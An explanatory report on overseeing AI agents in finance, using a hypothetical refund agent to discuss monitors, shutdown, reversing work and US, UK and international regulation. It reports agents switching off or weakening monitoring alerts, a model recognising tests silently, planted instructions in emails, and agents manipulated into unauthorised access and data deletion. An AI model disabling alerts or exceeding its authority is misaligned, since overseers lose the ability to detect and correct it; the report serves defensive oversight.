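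Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If the refund agent made ten tool calls per dispute and each call had an independent 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 4% of disputes, or nearly 400 a month.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate. Its tasks made the user's goal clear but not how much the agent was allowed to do, such as which old files it could delete. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 81% of the 142 actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the 111 acceptable ones. Judging by its figures, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the monitor, because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without this check. The test deliberately used ambiguous tasks, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

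Evidence from ordinary use is more favourable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. Users may have chosen different settings for different work, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

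The information a monitor receives also limits which mistakes it can find. If the refund agent's monitor saw only the dispute and the tool calls, it could block a £600 credit on a £60 claim, but it would need the courier's data to detect that the agent had looked up the wrong parcel. If it also read the shop's emails, though, a dishonest shop could plant instructions in them for the monitor as well as the agent.

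#### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its errors. If the model mistakes a neighbour's doorstep for the customer's in a blurred photograph, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. Different models can share weaknesses too, because developers train them on much of the same public text. In the programming tests described earlier, models were overconfident about one another's work as well as their own.

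Suppose 40 of the refund agent's 100 monthly errors come from weaknesses it shares with the monitor, and the monitor catches none of those 40. Even if it catches 83% of the other 60, it catches only about 50 of the 100. To find such gaps, the bank can plant errors, as it does for clerks, and measure the monitor's catch rate for each kind of error.

A monitor from another supplier may help, and it protects the bank if one supplier's update damages its model. Giving the monitor separate evidence may help more. For example, ordinary software could fetch the tracking number from the shop's order and compare it with the one the agent used, without interpreting any text.

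Some regulators are also experimenting with AI monitors. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and says they cover AI ranging from older machine learning to agents. According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO found that some member authorities are trying out "AI as a judge", its term for AI that assesses and oversees other AI systems. An authority that used the same judge for many firms could overlook the same fault at all of them.

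IOSCO has since begun reviewing firms' practices, including how they keep records of their AI systems and report on them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) gives 26 June as the deadline for survey responses.

#### Looking inside the model

Monitors that read an agent's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective, because newer models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

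*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for putting a model's internal activity into words. One language model turns the numbers inside the monitored model into a written description, and a second model tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The pair is trained to bring the recovered numbers closer to the originals, so the descriptions come to contain more of the information. The method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, which is a reason to check agents on live cases as well as in tests.

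Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the supplier to run such a monitor.

### When an agent fails without raising an alarm

Suppose the courier changes its system and starts returning blank tracking records. The refund agent treats each blank as a parcel that never arrived and refunds the customer. Every refund goes to the right card for the right amount, so no alert fires. The bank would notice only when the share of refunds rose or a clerk happened to inspect one of these cases. It could prevent these refunds by having the software reject blank records instead of passing them to the agent.

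Sometimes an agent disables monitoring alerts. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened or turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks and said it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

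The agent's login should therefore have no power over the monitoring software. The bank should treat silence from the monitoring software as a possible fault. The software can send a signal every few minutes to a separate program, which alerts staff if the signal stops. Each morning the bank can also submit an invented dispute, with its payment blocked, that should trigger an alert, and investigate if none arrives.

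Counting cases also helps. If 330 disputes arrive in a day, each should end the day either decided or on the list of open cases. If one is missing, a customer may still be waiting for a reply even though every screen at the bank looks normal.

### Pausing the agent and revoking its access

If the bank finds a fault, it can pause the agent by giving it no new disputes and letting it finish its current step. The agent keeps its place in each case and can resume. A pause is enough for a suspicious rise in refusals, but it depends on the software that runs the agent. If that software is faulty, or an attacker controls the agent, the bank should revoke the agent's credentials (the logins and digital passes it uses to reach other systems) so that the payment system rejects its requests.

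Revoking an agent's access may not stop it at once, because many systems issue temporary passes that work until they expire, even after the bank cancels the login. If a pass lasts an hour, the refund agent could still send 40 refunds of up to £500 each under the caps described earlier, or up to £20,000 in total. The bank can issue passes that last only a few minutes, or have the payment system check every pass against a list of cancelled ones. It also has to cancel any helper agents' passes and hold refunds already in the queue.

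The bank can revoke some of an agent's permissions and keep the rest. According to The Asian Banker, the Financial Stability Board's draft recommends access systems that can change an agent's permissions in real time based on its behaviour and the context. The bank could withdraw the refund agent's power to post credits and send letters but let it keep reading files, so that it can still help clerks find information.

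Software can also stop an agent automatically. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. If nobody is available, the software ends the session. The limit prevents an agent from trying one route after another until one is allowed.

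Any clerk on duty should be able to pause the refund agent without asking a manager, because an unnecessary hour's pause delays only about 14 disputes. Stopping other agents can do more harm. A bank that stops its fraud-detection agent may let through payments on stolen cards. European trading rules require firms to be able to cancel unexecuted orders immediately, but cancelling them doesn't remove the risk from shares that a trading agent has already bought. The firm has to decide in advance who or what will take over, such as a trader who can sell the shares or an older set of fraud rules.

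### Finishing or reversing half-done work

When the refund agent stops, its open disputes will be at different stages. Staff need the audit trail to find out where each one stands, because the right response depends on what the agent has already done:

| What the agent has done | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Read the file | Start the dispute again |
| Asked the shop for proof of delivery | Take over the deadline and watch for the reply |
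| Promised the customer a refund but not posted it | Decide whether the bank should keep the promise |
| Posted the credit but not closed the case | Check the ledger, then close the case without paying again |
| Closed the case | Recheck it if the fault could have affected it |

In the fourth situation, a clerk who sees an open case and no note of a refund may pay the customer a second time. If the payment system accepts only one refund per dispute number, it will reject the duplicate.

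The bank reverses a wrong refund by posting a new entry that takes the money back. The original entry stays in place, so the record still shows what happened. The customer may already have spent the money, and an unexpected £60 debit could make another payment fail. The bank may decide to accept the loss if the sum is small. If the agent wrongly refused a claim, staff have to pay the refund, explain the mistake and make up for any loss the delay caused.

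Reversing hundreds of refunds at once is also risky. If a program selects the wrong cases, the bank will take money from customers who were entitled to it. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse with a hurried repair. A bank would do better to try the reversal on a few cases and check the accounts before continuing. It shouldn't leave the reversal to the agent that made the mistakes.

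### Handing the work back to staff

New disputes keep arriving while the agent is off. If 330 arrive each day and a clerk can settle 30 a day by hand, the bank needs 11 clerks to keep up. If it has kept only four, they will settle 120 a day and the backlog will grow by 210 a day. After a five-day stoppage, 1,050 disputes will be waiting, and the four clerks would need about nine more days to clear them, even with the agent handling all the new cases.

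Clerks also need to stay in practice, because people lose skills they rarely use. The bank could send 5% of disputes, about 500 a month, to clerks who settle them without the agent. If 11 clerks took turns, each would handle about 45 a month. They would also need working logins, an up-to-date copy of the refund rules and case notes that a person can follow.

The bank can test all this by switching the agent off for an afternoon, counting how many disputes staff settle and checking whether they can tell what stage each open case has reached. If staff can't keep up, the bank needs to decide which disputes they should handle first. Claims with a deadline and claims from customers who urgently need the money are obvious candidates. An ordinary program could automatically refund a customer's first claim if it is under £20.

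## What do United States financial regulators expect?

The federal banking agencies have no binding rule specifically for AI agents. They expect a bank to obey the same laws whether a clerk or an agent does the work, and to consider tighter controls where an agent's mistakes could do more harm. In November 2026, one agency published a framework for its examiners that gives the most detailed account of what this involves. Brokers have a more definite duty, because a binding rule already requires them to supervise their business whatever technology they use.

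### The gap in the April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced SR 11-7, the old guidance on statistical models. They were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

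The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model, but not the refund agent or the simple program that could refund every first claim under £20.

The exclusion had a limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. In a passage quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance practices for systems outside the guidance.

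Binding laws also continued to apply. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) mentions fair lending, consumer disclosure and the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. If an American bank ran the refund agent, Regulation E would cover claims that a debit card payment was unauthorised. The bank would generally have ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally credited the customer's account. The bank would be in breach if it missed the deadline, whether an agent or a clerk was handling the claim.

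These laws specify the result a bank must achieve, but not how many disputes to test an agent on or how often to repeat the test. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have. Steptoe's summary of the regulatory background, dated 16 November, covers the April guidance and later frameworks but does not mention a request. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

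### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54 (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026) and an accompanying framework for bank examiners. The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a supervisory framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

In the framework, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term follows an executive order and doesn't refer specifically to machines that outperform people at everything. It covers a tool that drafts internal memos as well as an agent that moves money. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the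 rest.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It tells examiners that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations for the refund agent:

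| Pillar | What it covers | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | May the agent refuse claims, or only pay them? |
| Risk | The consequences if an action is wrong | How many customers could one fault affect before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Is the £500 limit in the prompt or in the payment system? |
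| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Who receives its alerts at night? |
| Resilience | Containing and repairing failures while business continues | How many disputes can clerks settle while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did staff last test the kill switch? |

Under the first pillar, the OCC suggests that banks describe an agent's limits in testable terms. For example, an auditor could compare the agent's log with its authority if that authority were written as "refunds up to £500 to the card used for the purchase, and opens only the records of the customer in the dispute", but "settles card disputes" would be too vague. Mayer Brown notes that, under the framework, an action beyond these limits, such as searching unrelated customers' records, may count as a control failure even if the result is reasonable.

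#### Human approval and monitoring

The OCC's framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. Under its definition, monitoring generally counts as human-on-the-loop only if the person has the "authority and practical ability to intervene", according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

That condition matters for the refund agent because its credits usually go out before anyone monitoring it sees them. If the bank held each decision for an hour before carrying it out, about 14 would be waiting at any time, and a clerk could stop one that looked wrong. Without a delay, the clerk would usually find a mistake only after the credit had gone out, but could still pause the agent to prevent more.

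The OCC also warns against approval that amounts to "a nominal click". According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action. Large numbers of approvals can undermine oversight, which fits the experiments on reviewers described earlier. The bank could base the amount of human involvement on the number of cases as well as the harm each might do.

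Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions so that they can show whether oversight worked. For the refund agent, a log of 500 approvals would not show whether clerks had reviewed what they approved. The bank would have a stronger case if it also recorded how many deliberately planted errors the clerks rejected.

#### Risk tiers

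The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring reproduces the OCC's descriptions and examples, shortened here:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly alone; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; human-on-the-loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts |
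| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions with mandatory human-in-the-loop approval; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summarising documents for credit memos, research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; fully controlled by people | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

According to Steptoe, the OCC bases the tiers on seven factors: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the system or relies on an outside supplier.

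The refund agent most resembles the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1, because it decides claims and posts the money without approval. Tier 1 is the safer choice for an agent that acts alone and settles 10,000 disputes a month, since a wrongly refused customer may miss a rent payment. A bank might still argue for Tier 2, because a £60 credit is small and the bank can often take it back.

If a clerk had to approve every decision, the refund agent would probably belong in Tier 2. It would meet the Tier 3 requirement for human approval, but it reads customers' payment records, which are hardly "limited" in sensitivity. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority or access can move it to a different tier, even without any technical change to the model. The bank should therefore reassess the agent if it raises the refund cap from £500 to £5,000.

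An agent's tier doesn't determine which controls it needs. According to National Law Review, the OCC requires neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank gains little by classifying its agent as Tier 2 instead of Tier 1 if an examiner can still ask why nobody reviews refusals.

The risk classification of a coding tool depends heavily on its access. The OCC gives general code assistance as an example of low risk, and assistance with changes to internal code or data access as an example of high risk. An agent that suggests a formula to an engineer could be in Tier 4, while one that rewrites the bank's refund rules could be in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring links this to a May 2026 advisory from New York's financial regulator, which mentions extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-written code before it goes live.

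#### Testing and shutdown

Testing an agent once before launch may not be enough, because its prompt and model can change later. National Law Review says the framework covers several kinds of test, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail, and tests in which a language model judges the results. How often a bank tests, and how independent the testers are, may depend on the system's importance.

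Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The bank would learn little about rare events from a sample of past disputes, so it would also need to test the agent with deliberate attacks and simulated cases, and set payment limits that work even if the tests missed something.

The OCC also recognises that an agent can run without technical faults while doing the wrong thing, as when the refund agent mistakes blank courier records for lost parcels. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes safeguards for this, including rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers, which automatically stop an activity when it crosses a threshold. Banks should also consider how to suspend or terminate an agent and what will replace it.

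After stopping a faulty agent, a bank still has to repair the harm. In another article about the framework, National Law Review recommends that banks check whether they can revoke an agent's access, preserve its prompts and logs, and reverse unauthorised actions. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests banks respond to a "misfire" by finding every affected customer, assessing the harm to each and having someone independent verify that the repair is complete. For the blank courier records, the bank would have to search every dispute the agent settled during the fault, including those where the customer didn't complain.

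#### Suppliers' and customers' agents

A bank generally stays accountable when an outside company supplies or runs its agent. The OCC suggests that the bank consider whether its contract provides advance notice of important changes and the right to test or terminate the system. These terms would help when a supplier's update makes the refund agent misread tracking numbers. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, proposed sharing more responsibility with suppliers, as customers and providers already do in cloud computing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

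Banks have less control over agents that act for their customers. Crowell & Moring reports that some banks restrict agents' use of customers' logins or revise customer agreements to cover agents. If a customer's agent buys the wrong shoes, it may be unclear whether the customer authorised the payment under Regulation E. The answer depends on the customer's instructions and the circumstances of the payment, not only on whether the customer gave the agent access to the account. A bank's refund agent could soon receive such disputes, and it would be sensible to send them to a person until the law is clearer.

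### What examiners were asking banks in October

US regulators were questioning banks about agents before the OCC published its framework. Reuters reported on 13 October 2026 that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning banks of all sizes, in writing and in person. The report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), carried by Khaleej Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the three agencies declined to comment.

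According to these people, the regulators wanted to know:

- what limits banks place on AI systems, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether people remain involved in key decisions
- whether banks can track and audit what an agent decided
- how banks can shut an autonomous system down

Many of the questions were about agents in cyber defence, where an agent might identify a threat and respond to it. Regulators also asked whether banks used AI developed in China. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and were "not yet being prescriptive" about what banks should do.

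The October questions overlap heavily with the framework, so a bank could use the same records to prepare for both. Steptoe suggests having risk assessments, defined limits on autonomous actions, test results, procedures for escalating or overriding decisions, and records of incidents and repairs. For the refund agent, the most persuasive items would probably be the error rate by type of dispute, the share of errors the clerks catch, and the result of the last shutdown exercise. An examiner can check these against the bank's logs more easily than a policy document.

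### How much force does the framework have?

The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC wrote it for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown describes the framework's language as largely permissive, covering what banks "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC expects to revise it.

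Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) expects that examiners may still refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, so a bank that ignored it could struggle to answer their questions. But examiners have limited power to demand changes if they dislike the answers.

The main formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", a finding that the bank has to correct. Under OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared, the agencies can issue one only if the bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law, or has followed an imprudent practice that meets their criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explains that departing from the framework isn't enough, and neither is the possibility of a future violation. The Federal Reserve has set out its own approach.

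For small, frequent transactions, a weak control may not justify a formal finding until it has harmed somebody. If an examiner discovers that nobody at a large bank has ever tested the refund agent's kill switch, the examiner can raise the concern. But the bank has broken no law, and the agent's payment caps limit a one-day loss to £20,000, which is unlikely to count as a material financial risk to a bank of that size. If the agent had already missed Regulation E deadlines for hundreds of customers, the examiner could cite a violation.

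An agent that sends £10 million treasury payments is different, because the financial-risk test can justify a finding before any loss occurs. The bank's size also matters. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces the OCC's statement that it may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not lead to similar action against a community bank.

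The OCC's framework does not cover state-chartered banks, but the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, published its own AI framework for examiners in September 2026. Steptoe describes the Conference's framework as similarly risk-based.

### What brokers have to do

FINRA regulates brokers, and its supervision rule, Rule 3110, is binding. The rule requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. The firm must put its supervisory procedures in writing, and it keeps final responsibility for supervision. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI.

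Rule 3110 refers to people, and although an AI agent isn't a member of staff, the firm must still supervise the employees who deploy it and the business it handles. If an agent emails customers about investment funds, the firm's procedures for reviewing correspondence have to cover those emails. FINRA allows firms to base this review on risk, so nobody has to read every message, but the firm must be able to defend how it chooses which ones to check. One misleading email wouldn't prove that the supervisory system was unreasonable, but a system with no realistic way of finding such emails would be much harder to defend.

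FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, names several risks specific to agents:

- An agent may act without a person validating or approving the action.
- It may go beyond the scope and authority that its user intended.
- Its many steps of reasoning may be hard to trace, which complicates audits.
- It may store, disclose or misuse sensitive information.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the industry knowledge that a complex task requires.
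- Badly designed rewards may lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets.

The last risk would arise if a firm judged a trading agent by the commission it earned, since the agent could raise its score by trading too often. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to require human-in-the-loop oversight, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict what they do. FINRA's report creates no new duties, but following these suggestions could help a firm show that its supervision is reasonable under Rule 3110. Orders an agent sends to an exchange must also pass the controls in the market access rule.

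### Is non-binding guidance enough?

The main argument for flexibility is that agents change quickly. The best score on the simulated bank test doubled between March and December 2026, so a rule based on March's agents could have required tests or approvals that made little sense by December. Banking trade bodies had already told regulators that the validation methods in SR 11-7 were poorly suited to agents. The FDIC also suggests in its request for information that banks may need room to "pilot, test, and iteratively improve" new tools before fully integrating them into critical live systems. It asks how examiners can distinguish careless adoption from controlled experiments, because it doesn't want examinations to deter banks from adopting technology that could make them safer.

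Critics are more worried about what examiners can do when a bank's controls are poor. FedScoop reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the heads of the three agencies urging them to rescind policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats. Ruben Gallego, another committee member, warned at a hearing that agents searching for risk on customers' behalf could cause a run on banks. Examiners could do little about such a fast-moving danger if they had to wait for a violation before acting.

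Hsu's 2024 speech supports being stricter about when banks give AI a larger role, though not necessarily through a new rule. Hsu compared AI with electronic trading, where firms first used computers to inform people's decisions, then to assist them, and finally to act for them. He argued that banks should have proper controls and clear accountability before each move, because the damage from weak controls rises steeply. The OCC's framework follows similar reasoning, but the bank largely decides whether it is ready for the next stage.

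Rapid change is a strong argument against detailed technical requirements but a weaker one against binding duties in general. Rule 3110 and the market access rule bind firms without specifying what kind of software they must use. A comparable rule for banks could require them to be able to stop any agent that moves customers' money, and to test that ability regularly, without prescribing how. Before an agent harmed anyone, an examiner could then act against a bank that hadn't tested its kill switch. Such a rule wouldn't guarantee good controls, since the market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million.

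## What do regulators in other countries and international bodies expect?

Outside the United States, the laws in force mostly establish who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and leave firms to decide which actions a person should approve. The more detailed texts on approval and monitoring are guidance or drafts. The main exception is the European Union, where a binding law on human oversight will cover some financial agents from December 2027.

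### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its twelve sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four concern firm-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing each use of AI, including human oversight.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board asked firms to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. It suggested that firms forbid agents from taking some actions and require approval for others, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope. The final text is firmer. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to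 set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. It also dropped the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The change matters most for agents that can do a lot of harm in one step. Under the final text, a bank could still let its refund agent pay £60 without approval, but it would struggle to justify letting a treasury agent send £10 million payments unchecked.

The June draft was more specific about agents that handle money, especially customers' money. It suggested that one person approve payments above a certain value, or that two people authorise them. It also suggested keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person carries out each payment. That would be expensive for the refund agent. If the agent decided to pay 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly disputes, a clerk who spent one minute releasing each refund would need about 133 hours a month. A minute is hardly enough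 time to check a courier's record. A value threshold would cost much less, but the Board left firms to choose the value.

The Board also wants firms to check that their oversight works. In the draft, it calls oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and the staff who monitor an agent in use should not be the people who built it. Firms should also look into reviewers who approve everything, or who overrule the agent so often that the agent must be faulty.

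These checks are sensible but incomplete, because a high approval rate doesn't show whether a clerk is paying attention. Planting errors to see whether the clerk catches them would show this, but the draft's section on human oversight doesn't mention the technique.

The draft recommends testing an agent by having people try to push it outside its limits. A case study in the final report supports this. DIGIT describes a large life insurer whose testers found they could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

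None of this is binding. The Board's charter gives its decisions no legal force, and IOSCO's toolkit for securities regulators is non-binding too. The Board describes the practices as a menu, from which a small firm with low-risk uses might take only a few items. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected in its response to the draft that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose from the menu themselves. It warned that the document could end up validating "whatever an institution was already doing".

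That objection is valid, but the Board can't fix the problem by rewriting its text, because only national authorities can make a practice mandatory. The Board notes that following its practices doesn't excuse a firm from complying with local law.

### United Kingdom: named managers and customer outcomes

British regulators rely mainly on two sets of binding rules that predate AI agents, and have no separate rulebook for them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people accountable for parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty makes the firm accountable for how its retail customers fare.

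Under the senior managers' part of the regime, a firm assigns each important area of its business to a senior manager, whom the regulator must approve. A formal statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

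The certification part covers staff below that level whose jobs could cause significant harm. The firm must confirm every year that they are fit for the work. One of these jobs is approving the use of a trading algorithm, or a significant change to one. The regime has no equivalent job for approving a refund agent, although a bank could create such a job itself.

An agent can't take over any of these responsibilities. It has no legal personality under English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If the refund agent wrongly refuses hundreds of claims, the bank and the manager in charge of disputes have to explain why.

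The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate in ways customers can understand, and provide adequate support. They must also monitor results, including whether some groups of customers do worse than others.

The refund agent's results would be easy to monitor in this way. Suppose it refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims in a month, including 260 of the 1,000 from people who live in flats. It has then refused 26% of claims from flats and about 19% of the rest. The gap is about five times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the bank would have to look for a cause. The cause might be legitimate, such as more false claims from flats. But if the agent was demanding doorstep photographs that couriers can't take in a shared lobby, the bank would be causing foreseeable harm.

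#### What the Mills Review recommends

The FCA's board commissioned a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Its chair, Sheldon Mills, published the results in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing rules are sound but become harder to apply as AI systems gain autonomy. The review names five roles that a person can have, and judges how well each set of rules works for each role. The refund examples in this table are illustrations:

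| Person's role | Example | Senior managers' rules | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk asks an AI tool to summarise a courier's record | Work well | Works well |
| Collaborator | A clerk and an AI tool work through a dispute together | Work well | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a refund and the clerk decides | Work well, but the clerk may need to challenge the AI | Works well, with some questions about fair value and suitability |
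| Approver | The AI prepares the refund and the clerk authorises it | Responsibility is clear, but oversight gets harder | Customers' consent and understanding become harder to show |
| Observer | The AI pays refunds within limits and staff monitor it | Responsibility is clear, but human control is hard to prove | Good outcomes may be hard to prove |

The refund agent is already in the last row. The regulators' survey found that very few British firms have reached that row, so most of the difficulty Mills describes is still to come.

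Mills makes seven recommendations. The third, which is the most relevant to supervising agents, is that the FCA should track how quickly firms move towards the lower rows of the table and clarify how the rules on managers and customers apply there. Firms should be able to show how they control an agent after launch as well as before, with continued testing and controls that detect when it leaves its expected bounds. If supervisors find that clearer explanations aren't enough, the FCA should consider changing the rules.

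Mills also wants the FCA to lead work on a framework for agents that act for consumers, with a verifiable, limited mandate that the customer can withdraw. The review recommends that the FCA use AI in its own supervision, to spot patterns that no single firm can see. For example, if ten banks used the same model and a supplier's update made all their refund agents misread tracking numbers, each bank might see only a small rise in complaints.

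The review isn't binding on firms or the FCA. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA is building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work, but it won't create the public financial guidance tool that Mills proposed. The review also barely covers trading between institutions. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) warns wholesale firms not to assume that its findings apply to them.

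#### What the FCA has published since

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples cover AI that a firm develops itself, buys from outside suppliers or gets as part of other products. A bank therefore can't disclaim responsibility for the refund agent just because it bought the agent.

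The poor examples include firms that added governance only after putting a system into use, and firms that didn't adapt their monitoring when the system changed. One good example is a firm that keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot uses the list to pass people to human advisers. The refund agent could use a similar list to decide which refusals a clerk should see first.

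The FCA's examples create no new regulatory expectations, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Still, a firm that ignored the examples would find it harder to argue that its managers had taken reasonable steps. Mondaq expects that the FCA will want a clear answer on who oversees an AI system day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. The FCA has also said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses.

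The newest British statement is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which dates from late November and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Its main reminder, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), is that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations when it uses agents.

#### Can a manager answer for decisions nobody can follow?

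One objection is that this accountability may exist only on paper. The manager in charge of disputes can't read 10,000 decisions a month. If the agent's reasoning is opaque and the supplier has since replaced the model, even an expert may be unable to work out why the agent refused a particular claim. It would then be unfair to blame the manager, but there would be nobody else to blame.

The Mills review accepts that, without further guidance, autonomous systems could act in ways that no person can be said to control. No firm that responded to the review asked for the accountability model to change, but respondents did want a clearer account of what "reasonable steps" means.

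The law has never required managers to follow every decision their staff make, and the manager of a hundred clerks couldn't do so. Managers have to set up the work properly, watch the results and act on warnings. Judging whether they have done this doesn't require knowing how an AI agent reached any one decision.

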